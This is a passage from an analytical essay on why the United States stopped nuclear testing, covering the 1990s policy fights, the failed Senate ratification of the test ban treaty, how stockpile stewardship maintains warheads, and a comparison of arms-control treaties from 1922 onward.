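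*The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) is a first-hand account of the American response. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, had campaigned against testing and later worked in Clinton's White House, so he was not a neutral witness. He recalls that members of both parties in Congress took up Yeltsin's request. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached an amendment to an energy spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush very reluctantly signed the bill in October 1992.

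The law suspended American tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 more until 30 September 1996, but only to fix specific problems of safety or reliability. After that date, the United States could not test unless another country did. Clinton therefore took office in January 1993 with an end date for testing already in law.

### O'Leary and the laboratories

In the spring of 1993 Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, received a request to approve all 15 tests. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design American warheads, wanted six each, and the other three were for Britain, which had no test site of its own. O'Leary surprised her staff by asking to hear the arguments first. The laboratories' leaders presented their case, and she also invited four outsiders, including von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert who had disputed his old laboratory's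 arguments for testing.

The laboratories argued that American warheads would not stay reliable without tests. Their designers had pushed the yield-to-weight ratio as high as possible, which left little margin for error as parts aged. Russian warheads were heavier for their power, so the laboratories expected them to hold up better under a ban. The laboratories wanted to use some of the tests to develop sturdier designs.

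Kidder and von Hippel replied that the proposed tests did not meet the law's conditions. A safety test had to add a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The only new feature offered was an explosive that is harder to set off by accident, for use in submarine missiles. The Navy had already refused it because the extra weight could shorten the missiles' range. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that the test was vital to national security, but the laboratories did not seem to have a specific concern about any weapon.

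The other two outsiders favoured testing for political reasons. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and government adviser, thought the Senate would approve a test ban only if the laboratory directors supported it, and that the directors would support it only if they got the tests. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, wanted Britain to be able to test and saw no reason for the United States not to test if Britain did.

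O'Leary was not persuaded. Von Hippel recalls that Al Narath, the director of Sandia, which was responsible for the warheads' electronics, then suggested that the laboratories could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. Von Hippel identifies this as the origin of stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains warheads through experiments, inspection and simulation. This is one participant's memory of a conversation 26 years earlier, but the budget is consistent with it. The White House soon set a floor of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons work and told budget officials to let the laboratories decide how to spend most of it. American spending on warheads, which had been falling since the end of the Cold War, stopped falling in 1995.

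Von Hippel heard that the defense secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed O'Leary, but Clinton took her side. On 3 July 1993 he extended the moratorium. He conceded that more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but thought the harm would be greater, because they would undercut American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing.

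### From small tests to none

When negotiations opened in Geneva in 1994, several nuclear powers wanted to exempt tests below a certain size. France wanted to allow explosions equivalent to a few hundred tons of TNT, and Pentagon officials wanted to keep tests of up to about 500 tons, roughly a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

At around that size, designers can see whether boosting has begun. In a boosted warhead, a small amount of fusion gas inside the plutonium core greatly increases the force of the first stage. If boosting fails, the rest of the weapon may fail too.

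JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, examined these options in the summer of 1995. It found that tests too small to start boosting were of limited value to the United States. Tests of up to 500 tons could add to long-term confidence, but only if the laboratories continued them indefinitely, which would make the treaty a limit on test size instead of a ban. JASON had high confidence in the existing warheads, as long as the government paid for a strong stewardship programme. Drell chaired the study, and experienced warhead designers took part, so the laboratories could not easily dismiss it as the work of outsiders.

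France came out for a complete ban on 10 August 1995. A day later, Clinton (1995), in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, committed the United States to "a true zero yield" treaty, which would ban nuclear explosions of any size. A zero-yield ban avoids disputes over whether a given explosion exceeded the limit, like the one that held up the 150-kiloton treaty of 1974. But it also forbids very small tests, which Clinton admitted American monitoring would not detect with high confidence.

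### The six safeguards

Clinton attached six conditions to his decision (reproduced in the *Fact Sheet* from the State Department's International Information Programs). Several resemble the safeguards the Joint Chiefs obtained in 1963.

| Safeguard of 1995 | Fear it addressed | Nearest safeguard of 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| A stockpile stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments | Warheads decay unnoticed | Aggressive underground testing |
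| Modern laboratories that attract and keep scientists | Experts leave | The same |
| A basic ability to resume testing | A rival breaks out | Readiness for atmospheric tests |
| Research on better monitoring | A rival hides small tests | Better detection |
| Wide intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes | A rival develops new weapons in secret | Better detection |
| Withdrawal if the government can no longer vouch for a critical weapon | Only a test can settle a serious fault | None |

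The laboratories gained most from the stewardship and laboratory safeguards, which gave them money and a purpose. Some officials had considered Livermore redundant after the Cold War, and von Hippel describes a $3.5 billion laser project there as a lifeline.

The withdrawal safeguard probably mattered most to the military. In 1994 American negotiators had asked for a special right to leave the treaty after ten years, but Clinton dropped the request in January 1995 because other states objected. The safeguard restored some of what he had conceded. The president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the secretaries of defense and energy told him they no longer had high confidence in a weapon critical to deterrence. The laboratory directors and the commander of the country's nuclear forces would advise the two secretaries, so the people most worried about a ban gained a regular say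 in whether the United States stayed in it.

Clinton said Energy Secretary O'Leary and the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the arsenal without tests. He also said the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the stewardship programme. Two years earlier, their predecessors had opposed O'Leary.

### Who loses least when everyone stops

The lock-in argument for a total ban starts from the number of tests each country had conducted. The totals below come from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, as cited by the Congressional Research Service. The last column uses von Hippel's figures.

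| | Tests | Share of the total | Tests after the American moratorium began |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 50% | 0 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 35% | 0 |
| France | 210 | 10% | 6 |
| Britain | 45 | 2% | 0 |
| China | 45 | 2% | 8 |

The United States government gives its own total as 1,054, because it includes 24 tests held jointly with Britain.

Each additional test is less useful to a country that has already carried out a thousand. If the United States and China each held another 45, the American total would rise by 4 percent and the Chinese total would double. The United States would then have 12 times as many tests as China, down from 23 times. The United States also had the best computers and more data from past tests to check simulations against. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites an analyst who argues that a new round of tests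 would let Russia and China catch up. Experts interviewed for Defense News (Losey, *Experts*, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test with their own and have a chance to close the gap in knowledge.

China and France seem to have seen value in holding a few more tests before they signed. China's last series ran from October 1993 to 29 July 1996, ending less than two months before it signed. The series included eight tests, nearly a fifth of all China ever held. The Soviet Union had done much the same before it accepted the partial ban.

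Test counts overstate the American lead in one respect, because knowledge gained from tests fades. Many of the American tests were of weapons the country has since retired. Under a ban, test records also survive better than designers' skills, since a designer who was 30 at the last American test, in 1992, would be 64 in 2026.

The laboratories' claim about Russian designs is a more serious objection, since a ban could reverse the American lead if American warheads aged worse than Russian ones. Suppose 98 percent of American warheads and 94 percent of Russian ones would work today. If the American figure fell by 0.6 points a year without tests and the Russian figure by 0.2, they would be equal after ten years. In practice, the American decline seems to have been manageable. The laboratories widened the warheads' margins by adding boost gas. Von Hippel writes that by 2008 most of the American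 nuclear establishment believed it could rely on the existing designs indefinitely without testing.

A state could also try to cheat by setting off an underground explosion in a large cavity to muffle it, which is called decoupling. In the best conditions this can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, so a 1-kiloton test would look like one of about 14 tons. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that rivals could not significantly advance their weapons through tests too small to detect. JASON also had a low opinion of very small tests, but it was judging their value to a country that had already run a thousand tests, and a follower that had run 45 might learn more from each one.

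### How much the replacement programme caused

Congress had suspended tests and set an end date before the stewardship programme existed, so the programme cannot be why the United States stopped testing. O'Leary also seems to have doubted the case for the 15 tests before Narath made his suggestion. The laboratories could have appealed over her head, but the president and large majorities in Congress favoured a ban. Their request for money seems to have been an attempt to get good terms in a dispute they were losing.

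The end of the Cold War was a more basic cause. The United States did not respond to Gorbachev's testing pause in 1985, but the Soviet and Russian pauses of the early 1990s led to an American law within a year of Yeltsin's request. By then the United States needed few new warheads, so it had much less to learn from testing.

The halt in testing became a treaty by 1996 because a test ban by that year was part of the bargain for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The American response to China's test of October 1993 shows how much this mattered. Clinton had warned three months earlier that if another country broke the moratorium, he would order preparations to test and ask Congress for approval. Von Hippel, by then in the White House, argued in a memo that new American tests would lead Russia to resume testing and endanger the extension. He does not show that his memo changed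 anyone's mind. But the United States did not test, even as China carried out eight tests, and a government that cared only about its lead over China would have found that hard to accept.

The replacement programme influenced the decision of August 1995 more than any other factor. Without the directors' assurance, Clinton would have had to overrule them or insist on an exemption for small tests, which would have made a treaty harder to conclude. Carter had faced similar objections without such a programme to offer, and he gave way. The comparison is imperfect, since Carter was also contending with the Cold War, but it suggests that the programme turned an existing halt in testing into a commitment the laboratories could accept.

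It also changes how to count costs in the leader's test set out earlier, which treats a state as a single actor. The United States paid its own laboratories rather than a follower, and under Narath's terms it saved nothing by giving up tests.

### The Senate's refusal

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, called it "scarcely more than a sham" as a barrier to proliferation and refused to take it up. In the summer of 1999 Democrats pressed for a vote. On 30 September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered them one, with hearings to start the following week.

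The offer was a trap, or at least worked as one. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona had secretly been collecting promises from fellow Republicans to vote against the treaty, and the short timetable left its supporters no time to build public support. Once the supporters saw that they would lose, many senators on both sides wanted to postpone the vote, but that required unanimous consent and several refused. The treaty needed 67 votes. On 13 October it received 48, with 51 senators voting against and one voting present.

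Opponents doubted that the stewardship programme would work, that anyone could verify the ban, and that the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Kyl and his allies expected the United States to obey the ban while other countries cheated. The doubts about stewardship were reasonable, since the programme was only a few years old. Party also mattered, since 50 of the 54 Republicans voted no.

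The Senate had readily approved the partial ban of 1963, but that treaty let the laboratories keep testing underground, whereas the safeguards of 1995 offered them only a substitute for testing. Senators also had little to lose by rejecting the comprehensive ban in 1999. Russia and China had stopped testing and the American moratorium continued, so senators could expect to keep most of the benefit of a ban without making a permanent promise. This position was attractive to a leader as long as the followers also held back.

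### Forty-four keys to one lock

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. They are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification only by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states.

India was on the list against its will. It objected that the treaty set no deadline for disarmament and let advanced countries keep improving their weapons in the laboratory, which is the lock-in argument as a lagging power makes it. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, and *30 years later* (2026), by the international physicians' group IPPNW, recounts that the talks there ended in August 1996 without agreement. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. India, Pakistan and North Korea have since tested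 nuclear weapons, North Korea six times.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are now missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in November 2023. Interfax reported that foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said this restored the balance with the United States. Von Hippel thought in 2019 that the states that had not yet ratified would probably do so if the United States did, but this remains untested.

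The delay weakens verification. Until the treaty is in force, its organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site, and Kommersant notes that states have no legal duty to share data from their monitoring stations. Most share it anyway. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, told Kommersant that more than 90 percent of the planned 337 facilities were ready. Russia kept helping to monitor for tests after revoking its ratification, and finished the last of its 32 facilities a month later, in December 2023.

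### Trump's order and the charges of cheating

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, his new name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that it does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question.

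A week later Vladimir Putin said Russia had no plans to leave the treaty but would respond if the United States or another party held a full nuclear test. Kommersant reports that Russian officials received instructions to prepare the Arctic test site just in case.

Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia has carried out experiments with a nuclear yield above zero, and it has complained about secrecy at China's Lop Nur test site. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but Washington reads it as banning any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. In March 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told senators that both countries had held underground explosive tests and that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny it, and Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that some experts also dispute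 the charge. DiNanno said the US government had not decided what a testing programme would look like.

Even if the accusations are correct, they are a weak argument for large American tests. An equal response to very small hidden explosions would be very small American ones, which JASON thought would be of little use to the United States. If the United States held full-scale tests, Russia and China would be free to do the same openly, and they have more to learn from such tests than the United States does.

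So far the government has worked on detection. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at recognising small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* quotes an agency official as saying the team had prepared a very large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a muffled test. China allegedly uses such cavities to muffle nuclear tests, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

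Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made a different case for testing in November 2026. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026) reports his complaint that the models of how a nuclear burst affects electronics date from when transistors were thousands of times larger. This is a fair point about effects tests, which warhead stewardship does not replace. But his example was a Chinese explosion in space that disables equipment across Korea, and the 1963 treaty bars the United States from conducting such a test. Underground tests could expose components to radiation but could not reproduce a pulse over a whole country.

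By late November 2026, the United States had not conducted a nuclear explosive test since Trump's order. The 1992 law no longer prevents one, because its ban lapsed once another country tested after September 1996. The Congressional Research Service puts the preparation time at 24 to 36 months from a presidential decision, compared with a target of about two months for the simplest atmospheric tests in 1963. Much of the delay comes from safety and environmental rules that a president could waive in an emergency. Without a waiver, a test could not take place before late 2027, even if preparations began on the day of Trump's order.

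## How the United States maintains warheads without explosive tests

The United States held its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Since then it has relied on stockpile stewardship, the programme the laboratories accepted in place of testing. How well this programme works partly determines whether a test ban preserves the American lead or slowly erodes it.

### What an explosion used to settle

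During the Cold War, American warheads rarely grew old because new types kept replacing them. The country built about 70,000 warheads, of more than 70 types, according to an anniversary brochure by the Department of Energy (2015). In *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments*, a paper written at MIT, the Air Force officer Florick (1996) notes that most warheads had a design life of 20 years and that their average age had never come near it. The average was then 13 years. With no new weapons coming in, he expected it to reach 20 in 2004, when the oldest would be 35.

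The people who maintain an old warhead have to know whether it will explode with about the intended force, whether it will stay safe in a crash or fire, and how long both will remain true. Its materials can deteriorate even in storage. Plastics become brittle, metals corrode and explosives change chemically. Tritium, a radioactive gas that active warheads need, decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so crews have to replenish it. Plutonium's own radiation slowly damages it.

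Engineers can test most of a warhead's parts, such as its electronics and batteries, by running them until they fail. They cannot do this with the nuclear explosive package, the part that produces the nuclear explosion. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, explains that the processes inside the package are tightly linked, last a very short time and reach extreme temperatures and pressures, so some of them occur only in a real explosion.

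A nuclear test checked all of these processes at once and could reveal faults that nobody had thought to look for. But the United States never used tests to measure the arsenal's reliability by sampling warheads from it. Most of the thousand or so American tests explored new designs, physics, safety and radiation effects, and only a few gathered data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the package. According to GAO, confidence in the warheads rested heavily on the judgement of designers who had seen tests confirm their predictions. New designers also learned by comparing their predictions with test results, so the laboratories had to find new ways to train designers as well as to check warheads.

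### The yearly cycle

Each year technicians withdraw some warheads from service, take them apart and inspect them. Because they inspect only a sample, rare faults take longer to find than common ones. If technicians examine 11 warheads of one type a year and one in ten has a certain fault, they have a 69 percent chance of finding it in the first year and a 90 percent chance within two. If only one in a hundred has it, the chance within two years is 20 percent.

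When inspectors find something unexpected, the laboratories investigate whether it would affect the explosion. They draw on several kinds of work:

| Work | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of withdrawn warheads | The actual condition of the weapons | Rare faults |
| Studies of aged materials | Forecasts of later changes | Effects on a whole explosion |
| X-ray images of mock implosions | Movement of full-size models | Plutonium, which a substitute replaces |
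| Subcritical experiments | Behaviour of real plutonium under shock | A self-sustaining chain reaction |
| Laser fusion | Matter at temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion | Anything larger than a tiny sample |
| Computer models | A calculation of the whole sequence | Physics that nobody has put into the model |

The first subcritical experiment took place in Nevada in 1997. The Congressional Research Service had counted 34 by August 2025, a little more than one a year, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) plans to conduct three a year by the end of the decade. The experiments also exercise many of the skills that resuming full testing would require, which helps meet one of Clinton's safeguards.

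Analysts check the computer models against the records of old tests. They simulate a past explosion, compare the result with the measurements and adjust the model. Then they use it to predict how an untested warhead would behave after ageing or repair. The National Academies' *Overview* of the assessment method, part of a 2009 review for Congress, points out that testers rarely set off weapons that were close to failing. The laboratories most need data on such weapons, because warheads move closer to failing as they age.

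At the end of the cycle, the directors of the three laboratories write letters judging whether the arsenal is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing in the coming year. The commander of American nuclear forces makes a separate assessment. The secretaries of energy and defense send the letters and the commander's assessment to the President and Congress. If an urgent problem seemed to require a test, officials would report it at once instead of waiting for the annual letters.

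The directors' laboratories receive much of the money, which gives the directors a reason to vouch for the programme but also a reason to stress problems that need more research. The commander, whose forces have to rely on the warheads, is a useful check on the directors.

### Dividing the margin by the uncertainty

In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began to develop a common method for reaching a judgement from this evidence. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, by their senior weapons officials Goodwin and Juzaitis, named it the quantification of margins and uncertainties.

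The method suits any machine with a step that either succeeds or fails. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, written for JASON by Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), explains it with a petrol engine. The spark needs a minimum energy to light the fuel. Below that threshold the engine produces nothing, and well above it a stronger spark hardly adds any power. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected performance and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, is how far off the estimates of both might be.

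In an electrical example from the National Academies, a part needs 100 volts to work, give or take 5, and its circuit supplies 150, give or take 10. The margin (M) is 50 volts and the uncertainties add up to 15 (U), so M/U is 3.3. A ratio well above 1 gives confidence that the part will work, while a ratio near 1 means the part needs a closer look.

The laboratories list the steps that must succeed for a warhead to work and estimate a ratio for each. Suppose that for one step M is 10 and U is 4, giving a ratio of 2.5. Over 20 years, ageing cuts M to 7, and U grows to 5 because the materials are now older than any in past tests, so the ratio falls to 1.4. If both changes are steady, the ratio falls to 2 after eight years and would reach 1 after 30, so the laboratories can see well in advance when they will have to act. The National Academies thought the ratio most useful for this kind of tracking.

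The laboratories could bring the ratio back to 2.5 by changing the warhead to raise the margin to 12.5, or by doing research to reduce the uncertainty to 2.8. But Eardley and colleagues warn that changing a warhead to increase the margin may also add uncertainty. If the margin rises to 12.5 and the uncertainty to 6, the ratio is only 2.1.

### What the ratio does not prove

To convert the ratio into a probability, an analyst has to know what U stands for and how the errors are distributed. The next table assumes they follow a bell curve, except in the last row.

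| Meaning of U | Chance of failure at a ratio of 2.5 | Chance of failure at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 0.6% | 8% |
| Two standard deviations | less than one in a million | 0.3% |
| A firm limit on the error | none | none |

According to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the laboratories had no common rule in 2009 on whether U meant one standard deviation or two. Definitions of the margin also differ. Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty before stating the margin, which would reduce the 2.5 in the example to 1.5 and the 1.4 to 0.4. If large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, every figure in the first two rows is too low.

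A ratio also doesn't show whether a fault would affect a few warheads or all of them. The National Academies compare two hypothetical cases. In one, loose manufacturing means that 10 percent of the devices will fail. In the other, the devices are identical, but there is a 10 percent chance that scientists have misjudged some property of the material and every device will fail. Either way, a single device has a 90 percent chance of working. If a commander assigns two devices to a target, the chance that at least one works rises to 99 percent in the first case but stays at 90 percent in the second. Repairs and spares can deal with scattered faults, but a shared fault could disable a whole type of warhead, which is a good reason to keep several types.

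The ratio also covers only the failures that someone has listed. The reviewers found that the models omitted some physical effects known to be potentially important and treated others crudely. They also found that even the best computers could not run the most detailed models with full precision. Deciding whether a new problem was similar enough to past tests still depended heavily on expert judgment. A senior manager at Sandia told the National Academies that measuring uncertainty was a goal and "not a reality".

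### Money and computers

The figures below, in billions of dollars, cover all American work on warheads and come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2026, approved | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining, refurbishing and dismantling warheads | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Modernising factories and materials production | 5.3 | 8.8 |
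| Research, technology and engineering | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Infrastructure, security, transport and other costs | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Total | 20.4 | 27.4 |

The total request is 35 percent above the regular budget for 2026. A separate 2025 law added $3.9 billion, most of it for use in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* includes that money in its 2026 figure, which reduces the increase to about 13 percent. By July 2026 a House committee had proposed giving the NNSA 17 percent less than it requested across all its programmes.

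Prices have somewhat more than doubled since the White House set its floor of $3.6 billion a year, so the 2027 request is over three times that amount after inflation. Only part of the request is a cost of not testing. The research line, which pays for most of the science that replaced tests, is about a sixth of the total. It includes about $1.5 billion for experiments and assessment, $910 million for computing and $914 million for laser fusion.

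Computing was perhaps the hardest part of the original plan. The laboratories estimated that they needed machines about 10,000 times as powerful as the best then available, and a million times as powerful as those they used for routine nuclear calculations. They gave themselves ten years, so the power of the best machines would have to double every nine months.

The first machine to perform a trillion calculations a second arrived in 1996, and the first to perform 100 trillion in 2005, according to the Department of Energy. The current flagship, El Capitan, can reach 1.8 quintillion, 18,000 times the speed of the 2005 machine. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), the head of the NNSA told Congress that El Capitan had kept its ranking as the world's fastest computer in 2025. The added speed lets scientists run more detailed models and repeat them many times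 with different assumptions, but it cannot make up for physics missing from the models.

### Fusion and plutonium

The National Ignition Facility, the laser project that had been a lifeline for Livermore, heats and compresses a capsule of hydrogen about two millimetres wide. The laboratory had hoped to achieve ignition by 2012, meaning that the fuel would release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. It succeeded on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules from fusion. In April 2025 the facility produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.1, which Williams reported as a record.

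These shots help scientists check their models under conditions that otherwise occur only in stars and nuclear explosions, but they do not test a warhead. The directors had vouched for the arsenal for more than 20 years before ignition, so ignition cannot have been essential for keeping existing designs in service.

Research on plutonium had a more direct effect on policy. Each warhead has a plutonium core, called a pit, and the main American pit factory stopped production in 1989. The laboratories studied old plutonium and artificially aged samples to find out when damage from aging would begin to matter. JASON reviewed the results in 2006 and concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years.

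The finding has not ended the dispute over making new pits. In 2019 JASON complained that research on ageing had lost priority, and urged the government to restore production quickly as a precaution. Congress has told the NNSA to reach 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible, and the agency wants $4.9 billion for the work in 2027. It also plans to make at least 100 pits at Los Alamos by the end of 2028. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse the agency of taking shortcuts on safety to solve a problem that leading scientists have found does not exist.

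Arithmetic supports part of each side's case. At 80 a year, replacing 4,000 pits takes 50 years. If pits made in 1985 last for a century, the last replacement is due in 2085 and production has to begin by about 2035. That is a good reason to have a working factory but a poor reason to rush it. Rushing makes more sense if the government wants pits for additional or newly designed warheads.

### Assessments and refurbishments

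The laboratories had completed 19 annual assessments by 2015, and at one a year the total is now about 30. None has led to a nuclear test. In August 2024 the agency's head said there were "no technical reasons" to hold one. This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because a laboratory director who asked for a test would start a serious political fight and might hesitate to ask in a doubtful case.

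In a refurbishment, technicians repair or replace ageing parts to keep a warhead in service for another 20 to 30 years. In 2015 the Department of Energy planned to complete such work on five of the main types by 2031. Williams reports the following progress:

- In December 2025 workers finished the last upgraded W88, a warhead for submarine missiles.
- The first complete W80-4, a refurbished cruise-missile warhead, is due in 2027.
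- The W87-1, for land-based missiles, should enter production in the early 2030s, and the W93, for submarines, in the mid-2030s.
- The first B61-13, a new version of an old bomb, appeared in May 2025, almost a year early. By September 2026 one plant had made all the major assemblies it owed to the programme, seven months ahead of schedule, according to NNSA (2026).

### The doubts of the 1990s and the later reviews

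James Schlesinger, who had advised O'Leary in 1993, told the Senate in 1999 that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline without tests. In a letter that the Department of Energy reprints, the former senior officials Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch supported the research but said the programme was "not sufficiently mature" for anyone to know whether it could replace testing. Florick had wanted the treaty to permit very small nuclear experiments for similar reasons.

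The second objection has weakened more than the first over time. The programme has operated for more than three decades, and a 2012 National Academy of Sciences study concluded that the United States could maintain its warheads without tests into the foreseeable future, as long as it kept funding the work. Schlesinger's argument is harder to refute because it concerns a gradual loss that may not be visible yet.

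The NNSA itself made a version of his argument in 2007. It feared that repeated refurbishments would introduce many small changes, each harmless, until a warhead no longer resembled the design that had passed its tests. It proposed a replacement warhead with larger margins, but Congress refused to fund it. In 2009 JASON found no evidence that such changes had increased the risk to existing warheads, and judged that refurbishment could extend their lives for decades. Refurbishments can avoid much of the problem by keeping new parts close to the originals.

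Other reviews supported the method for assessing warheads but criticised how the laboratories used it. GAO found in 2006 that Los Alamos and Livermore calculated and combined uncertainties in different ways. It also found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had reported the method as 10 percent complete but could not show how it measured this. The administration replied that the laboratories were already using the method effectively. Three years later, the National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* called the method sound and valuable, but found the list of critical steps incomplete and asked for fuller documentation.

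Staffing may now be a bigger problem than physics, because the method relies on experienced designers. Setty (2026) reports in *GAO Finds Workforce Slump In Nuclear Weapons Agency* that the NNSA's mission-critical staff is still shrinking while its workload is the highest since the Cold War. According to GAO, many of the NNSA's research facilities are also decades old.

### A programme that can also design weapons

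India and other critics object that the laboratories can use stewardship to improve weapons as well as maintain them. The American government was open about this possibility. In its account of the programme's origins, the Department of Energy writes that it did not expect to produce new weapons, but that the laboratories would keep the ability to design them.

The models that predict how an old warhead will behave can also help predict how a new one will. The National Academies concluded in 2009 that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without explosive tests if its design was close enough to ones they had tested. The Academies could not say how close a design had to be, and asked the laboratories to find a way to measure closeness.

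This condition favours the leader, because American designers have far more past tests to work from than Chinese designers do. If each past test makes some range of similar designs safe to build, the Americans have a much wider range to choose from. Under a test ban, a leader with good computers could therefore keep developing weapons that a follower could not develop with the same confidence. The ban still rules out radically new designs for a cautious government.

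The United States has begun to use this freedom more openly. Williams told Congress in April 2026 that his agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. A new team aims to demonstrate novel systems within two years and deliver them to the armed forces within another two. The agency requested $499 million for such work, including studies of weapons against deeply buried targets. A defence bill before Congress would authorise up to two new or modified weapons. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service worry that new designs will lead to demands for explosive tests, because the more a warhead differs from older ones, the less their test records apply to it.

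## What the treaties have in common and where they differ

The table compares the treaties. SALT I has two rows because its two agreements limited different weapons in different ways.

| Treaty | Leader | Follower | Form of limit | Leader's main reason | Left unlimited | What happened to the lead | End or present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Britain in ships afloat, United States in building | Japan | Ratio, with a freeze on Pacific bases | Britain expected to lose a race; Congress might not pay for one | Number of cruisers and smaller ships | Held in battleships, lost for a time in cruisers | Japan gave notice in 1934; ended in 1936 |
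| London, 1930 | United States and Britain | Japan | Higher ratio for Japan, equal ceiling on submarines | Time for the United States to catch up in cruisers | Naval aircraft | United States caught up in heavy cruisers | Expired in 1936 |
| London, 1936 | United States and Britain | Japan, which refused to sign | Equal limits on ship size | Early notice of new ships | Number of ships | No clear effect | Parties raised the battleship limit in 1938; war followed |
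| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | United States | Soviet Union | Partial activity ban | Slower Soviet progress, less danger | Underground tests, number of weapons | Lost in missile numbers by 1972, uncertain in warhead design | In force |
| Non-Proliferation, 1968 | United States and Soviet Union | States without the bomb | Two classes | Fewer nuclear powers, even among allies | Arsenals of the five | Kept over nearly all members | In force; North Korea has left |
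| ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States, in technology | Soviet Union | Equal ceiling | Congress would not fund a large system | Research | Neither side built a large system | United States left in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | United States, in quality | Soviet Union, ahead in numbers | Freeze at unequal numbers | No programme to match Soviet submarines | Multiple warheads, accuracy, bombers | Grew in warheads, then shrank | Expired in 1977 |
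| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | United States | Russia, China and others | Total activity ban | Slower spread of the bomb, little left to learn from tests | Simulation, number of weapons | Probably kept in test knowledge | Not in force |

In most of these cases, the leading power gave up a freedom it did not expect to use much. The clearest exception is the American decision in 1922 to scrap battleships that were already well under construction.

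### Six reasons and the cases that show them

Leaders often expected their lead to shrink. The British Admiralty privately projected that the United States would stay ahead in a battleship race. In December 1961, experts told President Kennedy that the United States could fall behind within two or three years unless it resumed atmospheric tests. Both superpowers also expected to lose some of their advantage over other countries as more of them built the bomb. The 1930 treaty is an exception, because the United States was behind Japan in heavy cruisers and wanted time to catch up.

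A reluctant legislature helps explain American conduct in 1922, 1930 and 1972, but not the test bans, for which the government spent heavily on its laboratories. But leaders' statements about their legislatures are poor evidence. In *No Losers*, Perkovich quotes a secret letter of January 1967 in which President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defences and more offensive weapons. Less than three years later, President Nixon's first missile-defence sites survived in the Senate by a single vote. Opinion may have changed, but leaders also have good reason to tell a rival that their own legislature is eager for an arms race.

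Johnson had political reasons for wanting a treaty, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*. He hoped to avoid the cost of missile defences but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. A treaty would have let him save the money and show that the Soviets were holding back too.

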